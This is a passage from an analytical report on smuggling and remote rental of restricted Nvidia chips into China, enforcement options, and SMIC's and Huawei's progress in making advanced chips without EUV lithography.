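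To estimate diversion, Epoch AI collected alleged cases from indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025. They add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). The Supermicro case (141,000 H100e) and the Megaspeed case (111,000 H100e) make up nearly nine tenths of that total. Epoch AI then reduced the figure, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived. It assumed that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips. It subtracted roughly another fifth for errors in the reporting.

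In a rough hand calculation, three quarters of the Supermicro figure, half of the Megaspeed figure and all of the smaller cases add up to 191,000 H100e. Subtracting a fifth leaves 153,000. The last step is to divide this by the share of smuggling that has come to light, so the final estimate depends heavily on that share.

| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total (H100e) |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 1,530,000 |
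| 25% | 610,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of about 530,000 and a 90 percent range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Uncertainty about the detection rate alone therefore accounts for nearly all of that range. Epoch AI uses a central value of 25 percent for the detection rate, with a range of 10 to 80 percent in the main text and 10 to 60 percent in a note.

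The evidence for that central value is indirect. Epoch AI draws on studies of other offences, which estimate that about 25 percent of tax evasion and 33 percent of corporate fraud is detected. It argues that chip smuggling is more like these offences than like drug smuggling, because one arrest can expose years of earlier transactions.

Using a single detection rate for all cases is also questionable. Dividing by 25 percent multiplies every known case by four, which assumes about three undiscovered schemes of Supermicro's size for the one prosecutors found. Large schemes are probably easier to detect than small ones because they need big orders, warehouses and many accomplices. If so, the undetected traffic consists mostly of small deals, and the diversion method overstates the total.

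The resale estimate avoids this problem because it doesn't use the detection rate. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so brokers advertise and reporters can count them. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in July 2024, and The New York Times found nearly 100 shops a month later. Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 vendors for 2024 and 20 to 200 for 2025, when reporters published fewer counts. It assumes each vendor sold about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It allows for much larger sellers during the H20 ban in 2025, because the Financial Times found one vendor that sold about $400 million worth of chips.

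The middle of the 2024 ranges is about 75 brokers selling 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips. Some Chinese companies arrange their own smuggling, so Epoch AI thinks about 82 percent of the chips pass through brokers. Dividing by that share gives about 145,000. The simulation's median for both years together is 700,000 H100 equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. That range is wider than the diversion range because nobody knows how many chips a typical broker sells. Some brokers moved a few dozen chips a month, while one described a single order for 2,000.

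Epoch AI combined the two estimates by averaging random draws from each, with more weight on the diversion estimate, the lower of the two. The combined median of 660,000 is still above the midpoint of 530,000 and 700,000 because both distributions have a long tail of very high values, which pulls the median up when the draws are averaged. Averaging also raised the low end of the range to 290,000, above the low end of either estimate. This narrower range is reliable only if the errors in the two methods are independent. Their evidence overlaps somewhat, since the Supermicro servers that Financial Times reporters saw on sale may be the same ones that prosecutors say the defendants diverted.

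The earlier estimates are lower. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, developed the vendor method and applied it to 2024. ChinaTalk extended the estimates to 2025.

| Year | Earlier estimate | Chips | H100e | Epoch AI: chips | Epoch AI: H100e |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | CNAS | 136,000 | 103,000 | 169,000 | 159,000 |
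| 2025 | ChinaTalk | 216,000 | 312,000 | 280,000 | 480,000 |

The chip counts are fairly close given the uncertainty. CNAS's 90 percent range for 2024 runs from 17,000 to 772,000 chips. The gap is larger in H100e because the two groups differ on which chips were smuggled. CNAS assumed that a third of the chips smuggled in 2024 were A100s, while Epoch AI thinks they were mostly H100s and H200s. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes about as many Blackwells as older chips, partly because the Financial Times described the B200 as the most widely available model on the Chinese grey market.

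Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips resell for up to 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. In one reported deal, servers worth about $50 million sold for $103 million. Buyers may also struggle to keep a large cluster running because Nvidia will not service it, although ChinaTalk says it is unclear how much trouble other engineers would have with the repairs.

### The claim of 1.5 gigawatts

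In December 2026, Nanos and colleagues published a larger figure in SemiAnalysis. They say that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips, measured by the electricity the chips draw, have ended up in China. They do not give the number of chips or H100 equivalents.

A rough conversion of SemiAnalysis's 1.5 gigawatts into chips depends on the power each chip uses and the mix of models. An H100 takes about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, and a B200 about 2 kilowatts. The 1.5 gigawatts would power about 1.1 million H100s or 750,000 B200s, which at 2.5 H100e each make 1.9 million H100e. Splitting the power evenly between the two models gives about 1.5 million H100e, more than twice Epoch AI's median. If SemiAnalysis counted only the power of the chips themselves, the total would be higher, roughly 2 to 4 million H100e.

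Timing explains part of the difference. Epoch AI stopped counting at the end of 2025, and another year of smuggling at the 2025 rate would bring its median to about 1.1 million, the bottom of the converted range. The definition of "restricted" could also matter. Chinese companies legally bought about 1.5 million H20s before the United States restricted the chip, and those alone would draw roughly a gigawatt. If SemiAnalysis included them, its claim would imply much less smuggling than Epoch AI estimates.

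The two groups also use different evidence. SemiAnalysis compares the number of GPUs leaving the factories with the number that turn up in data centres outside China, and treats much of the difference as smuggling. Most of those data are private, but Nanos and colleagues support them with trade statistics. Taiwan records server exports by the country they are shipped to, while China records imports by the country where they were made. A Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia therefore appears as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's figures and as an import from Taiwan in China's. China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports to China.

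Ordinary servers account for some of that gap, since they fall under the same customs code and China can buy them freely. Nanos and colleagues therefore look at prices. Servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000, far more than an ordinary server, and the average jumped in 2026. They estimate that the suspicious trade in 2026 was worth $11 billion or more.

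At $400,000 for a server with eight GPUs, $11 billion buys about 220,000 GPUs. If all of them were B200s, they would equal about 550,000 H100e, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for all of 2025. But they would draw less than half a gigawatt, so the public statistics support only about a third of SemiAnalysis's claim. The statistics still suggest that smuggling continued on a large scale in 2026, after the best-known schemes had become public.

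### Huawei's orders at TSMC

TSMC had to stop supplying Huawei in September 2020. Four years later, the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B accelerator and found a TSMC die inside. The die appeared to match orders from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with ties to the bitcoin-mining company Bitmain. TSMC informed the US government and stopped shipping to Sophgo, which denied doing any business with Huawei. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025.

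Gregory Allen of CSIS wrote in March 2025 that government officials had told the think tank that Huawei already had more than two million Ascend dies. A 910B uses one die and a 910C uses two. By ChinaTalk's ratings for the two chips, two million dies could provide 670,000 to 770,000 H100e. That is about as much as Epoch AI's median estimate for all the Nvidia chips smuggled into China, though the dies came from a single customer account at one foundry.

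Actual output would have been lower, because some dies fail during packaging and Huawei needed memory for each one. Still, ChinaTalk counts about 600,000 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs made by the end of 2025, which together needed 1.9 million dies. TSMC could have supplied nearly all of them. This fits McGuire's suspicion that SMIC contributed little to these chips but does not prove it, because Huawei may have kept some TSMC dies for later.

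In 2023, BIS set a threshold of 50 billion transistors for suspicious Chinese orders, which may have been too high to catch Huawei's dies. Nvidia's A100, which TSMC made with a similar process, has about 54 billion transistors on 826 square millimetres. At that density, one of Huawei's 665-square-millimetre dies would have had about 44 billion.

Even so, this was probably the easiest of the leaks to prevent. TSMC had the design files and knew the die size, and a little-known company was ordering a very large number of dies. The January 2025 foundry rule makes such orders much harder to place, but by then the dies had left Taiwan, and neither TSMC nor BIS could get them back.

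### Renting chips abroad

Chinese developers could rent restricted chips without false papers. A data-centre operator bought Nvidia servers legally and leased some or all of them to a Chinese developer, which uploaded its programs and data and downloaded the results. The biggest customers were China's largest technology companies. ChinaTalk's estimate of just over a million rented H100 equivalents depends most on a cluster that Oracle, an American cloud company, provides for ByteDance in Johor, in southern Malaysia. It also includes Tencent and Alibaba projects across Southeast Asia and smaller arrangements in America, Europe and elsewhere in Asia. ByteDance also worked with Aolani Cloud. The least visible part of the market is the neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. ChinaTalk heard many accounts of Chinese customers pressing them for capacity, but could not find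 out how many neoclouds agreed.

Developers used these data centres to train models as well as run them. In March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, built models on Nvidia chips there, and planned to bring the models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2025). Carrying the data by plane avoided a slow network transfer.

Oracle later agreed to lease Tencent about 100,000 advanced chips in Southeast Asia for five years, for about $7 billion, but reportedly cancelled the deal, according to TechNode's *Oracle reportedly cancels $7 billion Tencent AI chip lease under US pressure* (2026). The price works out to $14,000 per chip per year, or about $1.60 an hour. If the chips were B200s, they would have added 250,000 H100e, nearly as much as Epoch AI's diversion cases combined. Tencent would have had them in working data centres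 with the manufacturer's support, without a smuggler's markup or the risk of seizure.

Chinese users who rent chips, unlike those who smuggle them, can lose access if the provider or its government ends the lease. Oracle cancelled the Tencent deal in early November 2026 after American officials objected, before the remote-access rule existed. Senior officials from Guangdong province had also put some pressure on Tencent, visiting the company and asking it to support Chinese chips.

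The remote-access business was still growing when the US government intervened. An October 2026 IFP study found that remote access could supply about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027 (reported in Chan 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*).

### Whether Washington could have stopped the smuggling

BIS has had few people and little money for this work. In 2024 it had one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia. Avellar and Grunewald blame its small budget and outdated technology for many of its difficulties. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the bureau for fiscal year 2027, which is less than the value of the servers that prosecutors say the Supermicro defendants diverted in three weeks. Avellar and Grunewald think that amount would still not be enough.

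By November 2026 the Trump administration had charged seventeen people in six smuggling investigations, but the cases come late. The Supermicro scheme allegedly began around October 2023, and prosecutors brought charges almost two and a half years later. An arrest can deter other smugglers and expose old deals, but the chips from those deals are already in use.

More inspections would help only if inspectors knew what they should find. According to Avellar and Grunewald, BIS has records of what exporters shipped over time, but most buyers are not required to keep a list of what is on site. An inspector can therefore count servers in a warehouse without knowing which serial numbers belong there. Certain approved data centres already have to keep such lists and report twice a year, so BIS could extend that requirement to other buyers. Inspectors would also have to switch machines on, because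 the dummy servers in the Supermicro case would have passed a visual check.

A cheaper test is to ask a buyer to send back a few randomly chosen chips at short notice. A smuggler who has only dummy chips cannot comply. Avellar and Grunewald rate this test as highly effective, though nobody yet uses it for export controls.

Their other promising method checks a chip's location by timing its replies. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key built into the hardware, which a dummy could not do. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the time the reply takes limits how far away the chip can be. If a message from a server in Singapore makes the round trip within 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 kilometres away. A round trip to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler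 cannot speed up the reply, so a chip in China cannot pass for one in Johor.

The method does not work on a chip that is still in its box. Smugglers could say that missing servers were in storage, as the buyer in the Supermicro case allegedly did. BIS would have to require every chip to respond by a set date and treat a missing response as a reason to inspect. With that requirement, the method would probably have exposed the Supermicro scheme within months. It could also have shown where Megaspeed's missing 50,000 GPUs were. But it would not have stopped Chinese firms from renting chips, since a rented chip is where its owner says it is.

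Some of the smuggling looks avoidable, because the known traffic is heavily concentrated in a few very large buyers that BIS could have checked thoroughly even with a small staff. How much those checks would have achieved depends on how much smuggling went undetected and what form it took. If the undetected smuggling consists of other large schemes, better checks on big orders would stop most of it. If it consists of thousands of small deals like those C4ADS traced, stopping it would be much more expensive, though each deal would matter less for frontier training.

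The United States also depends on other governments to enforce its controls. Fortune (2025) reported that in March 2025, when Singapore was prosecuting a fraud case over Dell and Supermicro servers sent to Malaysia, Singapore's minister K. Shanmugam said the government did not know whether the servers had stayed in Malaysia. Singapore had asked Malaysia and the United States for help. American officials cannot simply enter a data centre in another country, and a cloud company there may be an important investor in that country.

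### The market after the November rule

Companies began to pull back from Chinese tenants shortly before the remote-access rule took effect on 19 November. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes reports from early November that Nvidia wanted its cloud customers to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China. A week after the rule took effect, some sellers would no longer supply a neocloud that rented any capacity to Chinese companies, according to a CNBC report cited in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

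Nvidia also told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a Financial Times report described in Business Standard's *Nvidia halts shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026). It was unclear whether the halt would last or end once the companies had worked out how to comply.

These steps go beyond the rule, which requires licences for large rentals and for shipments to these countries but does not ban either. Sellers often overreact in the first weeks of a new rule because a violation would hurt them more than losing a sale. The scandal over Nvidia's links to Megaspeed gave them another reason to be careful. Some of this caution will probably fade.

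Stan reports that thousands of B300s, a newer Blackwell model, have come up for sale, many originally meant for data centres with Chinese tenants. Asian operators are looking for American customers, and the rental price of a B300 has fallen about 7 percent in a month. One would expect this if Chinese demand had dropped out of the market, but the fall is small and other buyers seem to be taking up much of the capacity. AI shares also fell sharply in November, so weaker demand elsewhere may explain part of the drop in rental prices.

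The reaction was stronger in China, where Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the remote-access rule "sets everyone back in China" and that companies would have less advanced compute no matter when they had started leasing it, Chan reports. Nvidia has also stopped shipping the H200 to China, according to Chan, even though some sales had American approval. Chinese developers lost much of their legal access at home and abroad in the same month, so it will be hard to tell how much of any slowdown the rule caused.

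The unwanted B300s could also end up in China. The chips' owners need to sell, and smugglers already have brokers and shipping routes in the region. A cloud company that once rented chips legally to a Chinese customer may now get its best offer from a reseller who asks few questions. BIS will have to watch those sales closely, or the rule could lead to some of the chips that Chinese companies used to rent being smuggled into China.

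## Can China make advanced logic chips without EUV machines?

If the United States closed the smuggling and rental routes, Chinese developers would depend on the chips that Chinese factories can make. Those factories have no commercial EUV machines, yet SMIC has sold 7nm-class chips since at least 2022. It prints the finest layers in several passes on older DUV machines, a method that gets harder and more expensive with each generation of chips.

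### Why light limits the size of a feature

Light spreads out as it passes through the narrow gaps in a mask, so lines that lie too close together blur into one another on the wafer. ASML gives the limit as

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

where CD (critical dimension) is the width of the smallest feature, λ is the wavelength, and NA (numerical aperture) describes how much light the optics can collect. The factor k₁ covers everything else, including the mask and the light-sensitive coating. Engineers can lower it with better techniques, but not below 0.25 in a single exposure.

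ASML's best DUV machines have a wavelength of 193 nm and an NA of 1.35, so their CD is 143 nm times k₁. The physical limit for k₁ is 0.25, which would give a CD of 36 nm. These machines achieve 38 nm, a k₁ of about 0.27, so there is almost no room for improvement. Most EUV machines have a lower NA of 0.33 but a much shorter wavelength of 13.5 nm, and they print 13 nm features at a k₁ of 0.32. The newest model has an NA of 0.55 and prints features of about 8 nm.

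Chip wiring consists largely of parallel lines with gaps between them, so engineers usually measure the pitch, which is the width of one line plus one gap. The smallest pitch a machine can print in one exposure is twice its smallest feature, so it is roughly 76 to 80 nm for DUV and about 26 nm for a standard EUV machine.

### Printing one layer in several passes

Multipatterning gets past this limit by letting the thickness of a film, rather than the light, set the spacing of the lines. The most common version for very fine layers works like this:

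1. The DUV machine prints temporary lines at a pitch of 80 nm.
2. Another machine coats them with a thin, even film that covers their tops, their sides and the gaps.
3. An etching machine removes the film from the flat surfaces, leaving a thin wall on each side of every line.
4. A second etch removes the temporary lines. Each line has left two walls behind, so the pitch is now 40 nm.
5. The walls serve as a stencil for etching the pattern into the layer below.

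Repeating steps 2 to 4 with the walls as the new temporary lines halves the pitch again. Engineers call one round double patterning and two rounds quadruple patterning.

SMIC needs both. Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart a Huawei phone chip made with SMIC's newest process and measured its layers under an electron microscope. In their report for the research firm SemiAnalysis, *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, they inferred the method from the pitch, which is the distance between the centers of neighboring metal lines.

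| Layer of the N+3 process | Pitch | Likely method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Upper wiring | 80–82 nm | One DUV exposure |
| Second and third wiring layers | 38 and 40 nm | Double patterning |
| Lowest wiring layer | 32.5 nm | Quadruple patterning |
| Transistor fins | about 32 nm | Quadruple patterning |

An EUV machine could in principle print any of these patterns in one exposure. *Extreme UV Keeps Pace with Moore's Law*, by ASML engineers Fomenkov, Hsu and van Es, explains that printing a fine pattern with 193 nm light takes several masks and many passes, and that EUV removes a number of those steps.

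The extra steps cost money, take up machine time and introduce errors. The method produces only long parallel lines, so the factory needs further exposures to cut them into useful pieces. At a pitch of 32 nm, a cut can be off by about 8 nm before it misses part of its line or damages the next one, compared with 20 nm at a pitch of 80 nm. The film also varies slightly in thickness, and an error in the first set of walls carries over into the second. In SMIC's lowest wiring layer, Ahmad and Wagner found line widths that alternate between about 21.5 and 24 nm, a typical sign of quadruple patterning.

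Each added step can also leave a particle or a flaw on the wafer. If each step spoils one die in a thousand, a hundred more steps spoil almost a tenth of the dies.

### What teardowns found in Huawei's phones

Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro on 29 August 2023, while US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting China. SMIC had made the phone's main processor on a 7nm process called N+2. This alarmed Washington because the October 2022 rules were meant to push Chinese factories back to processes less advanced than 14nm, and SMIC had instead moved forward.

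SMIC's 7nm phone processor should have been less of a surprise. CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* points out that TSMC had mass-produced 7nm chips without EUV by 2018. SMIC itself had been selling 7nm chips for cryptocurrency mining since July 2022, or possibly July 2021, though these were easier to make because they lack a phone processor's dense on-chip memory. SMIC had worked on its N+2 process since early 2020, and industry sources told CSIS that a factory can sometimes reuse more than 90 percent of its equipment when it moves between these process generations. SMIC already owned most of the machines it needed and mainly had to learn to use them better.

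The next process, N+3, appeared in late 2025 in the Kirin 9030, the processor of Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max. The teardown firm TechInsights called the process "China’s most advanced domestic semiconductor manufacturing to date", according to Bloomberg Law's *China’s Huawei, SMIC Make Progress With Chips, Report Finds* (2025). N+3 improves on N+2. Ahmad and Wagner found that one type of processor core took up 22 percent less area than in the previous chip, although its design had hardly changed.

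N+3's power efficiency is much less impressive. Ahmad and Wagner compared the Kirin's fastest core with the small, low-power core in a current Apple chip. Apple's core did 20 percent more work on 1 watt than Huawei's did on 4.5 watts, making it more than five times as efficient. That comparison is somewhat unfair to Huawei, because any core wastes power near its top speed. A fairer comparison is with Apple's fast core from 2020, which draws about as much power as Huawei's and is 57 percent faster. Part of this gap comes from Huawei's core design and part from SMIC's transistors, and the measurements can't fully separate the two. In July, *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) also described higher density but a significant efficiency gap against foreign chips.

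For AI, poor efficiency means higher electricity bills and more cooling per unit of compute, but China is shorter of chips than of power.

### Why some sources call N+3 "5nm"

SMIC has published no roadmap that identifies the process, so outsiders had to guess. Before the teardown, some thought the Kirin 9030 was a 5nm chip, while others thought it was a 6nm chip or used an improved N+2 process, according to TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*. TechInsights' own descriptions then added to the confusion. On 11 December 2025, in *SMIC N+3 Confirmed*, TechInsights described N+3 as a scaled version of SMIC's 7nm-class technology, "significantly less scaled" than the 5nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. A week later, in *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro*, it said its performance was approaching the 5nm class.

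Transistor density is the most useful test of how advanced a logic chip is, as long as everyone calculates it the same way. The standard measure is an estimate of transistors per square millimetre, based on the area of two common circuit blocks.

| Process | Million transistors per mm² | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TSMC N6 (improved 7nm) | 108 | In production |
| SMIC N+3 | 113 | In production |
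| TSMC N5 (5nm) | about 138 | In production since 2020 |
| SMIC N+4 | about 138 | Estimate for a future process |
| SMIC N+5 | about 164 | Estimate for a future process |
| TSMC N3P (3nm) | 224 | In production |

N+3 is about 5 percent denser than TSMC's last 7nm-class process and would have to be another 22 percent denser to match TSMC's 5nm process. It is therefore a 7nm-class process, though calling it 6nm would also be fair. The Asia Society was too generous in calling it 5nm-class.

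Two other numbers make N+3 look better than it is. Huawei credits the Kirin 9030 with 155 million transistors per square millimetre, which would put it ahead of TSMC's N5, but Huawei uses a different counting method. The lowest wiring layer has a pitch of 32.5 nm, tighter than the 36 nm in Intel's newest laptop processors. Intel supplies power from the back of the chip and doesn't need such tight wiring on the front, so the difference in pitch is little help in judging which process is better.

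### Why Huawei shrank its dies

A process that yields enough working phone chips may still yield few working AI chips, because their dies are much larger. SMIC doesn't publish its defect density, so the table shows yields calculated with the formula e^(−*DA*) for three possible values. A defect density of about 0.1 is typical of a mature process.

| Defects per cm² | Phone die (140 mm²) | Ascend 950 die (400 mm²) | Ascend 910C die (665 mm²) |
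| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 87% | 67% | 51% |
| 0.3 | 66% | 30% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 14% | 4% |

At 0.3 defects per square centimetre, two thirds of the phone dies work, but only one in seven of the large 665 mm² dies that Huawei used in 2025. A 300 mm wafer holds about 80 of these large dies, of which 11 work, or 143 dies of 400 mm², of which 43 work. Each accelerator needs two dies, so Huawei gets about five accelerators per wafer from the large design and 21 from the small one. Each smaller chip is less powerful, but the total area of working silicon per wafer more than doubles.

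At a defect density of 0.1, shrinking the die by the same amount would have raised yield by less than a third. The large die was reasonable while TSMC was making it. Huawei's decision to shrink it makes most sense if SMIC's defect density is well above 0.1, so it is indirect evidence of poor yields at SMIC.

Real yields may be somewhat higher than the formula suggests. Defects tend to cluster, which leaves more dies intact, and a designer can switch off a faulty section and sell the rest of the die.

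### Published estimates of yield and capacity

Analysts agree that SMIC's yields are low but rarely give a figure. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, attribute the low yields to the immature process, the export controls and the size of the Ascend dies. Epoch AI's example assumes a 70 percent yield for phone dies, which implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) goes furthest, arguing that yields on large dies will be too low for N+3 to be a viable way to make AI chips, and that China might continue mainly for national pride.

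That conclusion is probably too strong, because logic dies are a small part of an accelerator's cost. Epoch AI says Huawei bought roughly $500 million of 7nm wafers from TSMC through Sophgo, and Patel and colleagues say it got more than 2.9 million dies that way. That is about $170 per die. If SMIC's dies cost five times as much, a pair would cost $1,700, less than a tenth of the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for the better version of the Ascend 950. So Huawei can afford low yields as long as it has enough wafers.

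China appears to have enough production capacity. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity at 7nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, which they call a conservative estimate. They also cite reports that factories they believe Huawei owns could produce more than SMIC by 2026. If those factories all made advanced chips, the total would be more than double the SMIC figure, but many of them may make older ones. Ahmad and Wagner add that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to another Chinese foundry, Hua Hong, at the government's direction. That makes restrictions on SMIC alone less useful.

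Making a million accelerators a year, each with two 400 mm² dies, would take about 3,900 wafers a month at 0.3 defects per square centimetre, or 6 to 7 percent of SMIC's estimated capacity for 2026. At 0.5 defects, it would take about 8,600 wafers a month, or 14 percent. Phone processors and other Chinese AI chips compete for the same wafers, and nobody outside SMIC knows how much of its capacity can run N+3. Even so, memory is likely to limit Huawei's output in 2026 more than logic dies.

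### How much further DUV can go

SMIC still has ways to shrink its transistors. Ahmad and Wagner think N+4 could reach the density of TSMC's N5 if SMIC makes its circuit blocks shorter, moves the transistors slightly closer together and tightens the wiring. At least one more wiring layer, and probably two, would then need quadruple patterning. Intel and TSMC have used some of these techniques, so each is plausible, but SMIC would have to get all of them working together. Ahmad and Wagner expect N+4 to be harder and take longer than N+3.

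For N+5, they suggest SMIC could move the power wiring to the back of the wafer. This would leave more room for other wiring on the front, but SMIC would have to thin the wafer, flip it and align the new wiring with the existing transistors.

Epoch AI expects the first AI chip on SMIC's N+4 process to be Huawei's Ascend 970, due in late 2028. In 2020, Huawei was among the first customers for TSMC's N5 process. It would therefore take Huawei eight years to regain the density it had when the United States cut it off from TSMC, and TSMC's best process would by then be about twice as dense. SMIC can keep improving without EUV, but it is unlikely to catch up with TSMC that way.

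### Chinese lithography machines

A Chinese EUV machine would remove the need for most of this multipatterning. In December 2025, Potkin reported for Reuters in *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West* that a laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early that year. Two unnamed people with knowledge of the project said that former ASML engineers had built the machine by reverse-engineering ASML's, that it filled nearly a whole factory floor, and that it produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for working chips is 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

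The mirrors are the main weakness of China's prototype EUV machine. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine has to guide it with mirrors in a vacuum. These must be so smooth that on a mirror the size of the Earth, the largest bump would be no bigger than a toy car, according to heise's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system*. Chinese suppliers reportedly can't match that yet. The prototype also contains parts salvaged from older ASML machines and restricted components from Nikon and Canon. It shows that Chinese engineers understand how such a machine works, but they still have to make every part themselves and in quantity.

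ASML had its first working prototype in 2001, but chipmakers didn't begin selling chips made with EUV until 2018 and 2019. China should be faster, because it knows which approach works and has hired people who helped develop it. Even so, meeting the official target would mean doing in three years what previously took about seventeen.

News from 2026 mostly confirms that the work continues. Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, acknowledged in October that China is developing its own EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). The same month, a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a 15-watt EUV light source that it says is 90 percent Chinese-made. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) puts it three to five years from mass production. The coating on each wafer needs a certain dose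 of light, so a weaker source prints fewer wafers an hour. ASML's production machines use sources of about 250 watts or more, so a comparable machine with a 15-watt source would print at most about a seventeenth as many.

*China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that South Korean specialists doubt China can build a commercially viable machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspects that China's announcements of progress are partly meant to persuade Washington that the controls are pointless. Their forecast is compatible with the Reuters dates, since a laboratory could make a few working chips in 2030 and still need years to build machines that run day and night. Epoch AI also expects no useful Chinese machines before 2030.

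Multipatterning depends on DUV machines, and China's are closer to practical use than its EUV machines. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reported in July that China had begun producing its own immersion DUV machines. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts production at about five a year, compared with 130 for ASML.

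Five machines could still add useful capacity. If each handled 200 wafers an hour and ran 80 percent of the time, and every wafer needed 40 exposures, they would together support about 14,000 wafers a month, almost a quarter of SMIC's estimated advanced capacity in 2026. The early machines will probably be slower and less accurate, and quadruple patterning depends most on accuracy. Ahn told Jo that he had yet to hear of mass production on an earlier Chinese DUV machine that had drawn attention a few years before.

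One advantage of multipatterning for China is that it shifts much of the work from lithography to coating and etching, where Chinese toolmakers are far more competitive, according to James.

### LogicFolding

Huawei also wants to add transistors by stacking dies. Its semiconductor chief, He Tingbo, presented the method, called LogicFolding, in May 2026 and promised chips equivalent to 1.4nm by 2031. Bloomberg's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026) notes that TSMC plans to mass-produce its own 1.4nm chips in 2028.

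One way to improve a chip without shrinking its transistors is to split its circuit between two dies and join them face to face. The factory polishes both surfaces and fuses tiny copper pads on one die directly to those on the other, a technique called hybrid bonding. A signal that would have travelled a long way across a single die can then cross to the other die through a very short connection. Shorter wires use less power and need fewer amplifiers along the way, so the chip can also run faster.

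The first product was the Kirin 9050 Pro, which Huawei launched in a folding phone in September 2026 (TechNode, 2026). Photographs of the bare silicon show two dies of about 121 mm² each, one holding the computing circuits and the other mostly memory (IT之家, *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝*, 2026). Downing (2026), in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*, likewise describes the lower die as mostly cache memory and input-output circuits. This design is much less ambitious than splitting a processor core in two. Bùi, in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*, compares it to 3D V-Cache, in which the American company AMD stacks extra memory on a processor.

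By Huawei's own figures, the graphics processor uses 58 percent less power than its predecessor at equal performance, and the fast processor cores use 41 percent less. Some of the savings may come from changes in the circuit design. Supply of the stacked chip may be tight. In the Mate 90 series of October 2026, the Pro Max has the stacked chip, while the Mate 90 and Mate 90 Pro use other Kirin chips (Chu 2026, *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones*).

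AI chips will not use LogicFolding until the Ascend 990, due in 2030, according to Epoch AI's reading of Huawei's roadmap. Heat is harder to manage in a stacked AI chip because the chip draws hundreds of watts, compared with perhaps 10 for a phone chip, and heat from one layer has to escape through the other. Good yields are also harder to achieve with larger dies. If a factory bonds whole wafers together without first sorting the dies, both dies in a pair have to work. At 0.3 defects per square centimetre, about 48 percent of pairs of Kirin-sized dies would work, but only 9 percent of pairs of 400 mm² dies. Huawei could avoid much of that loss by testing the dies first and bonding only good ones, but this is slower.

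Export controls do little to stop this work because most bonding machines can still be sold to China. China's share of sales at the Dutch company Besi, the leading maker of machines that bond individual dies, rose from 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the last quarter. China also has long experience in packaging, and its memory maker YMTC already uses hybrid bonding.

Stacking doesn't save wafers, because a chip with two layers needs two dies. LogicFolding can therefore make each accelerator more powerful, but it cannot increase the number of transistors SMIC's factories produce.

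Huawei's density figures also need converting to the standard measure before they can be compared with TSMC's. Huawei says stacking raised density from 155 million to 238 million transistors per square millimetre, counting both layers over the same area. The standard measure gives 113 million for the earlier chip, so the stacked chip would be at about 174 million if the same ratio applies. That is still fewer than TSMC fits into a single layer of N3P. On the same basis, Ahmad and Wagner calculate that Huawei's roadmap reaches 215 million in 2030, about the density TSMC already offers in one layer. TSMC's customers can stack dies too, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia to do so in 2028 with its Feynman generation, at more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre.

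## Why Huawei's output stays small

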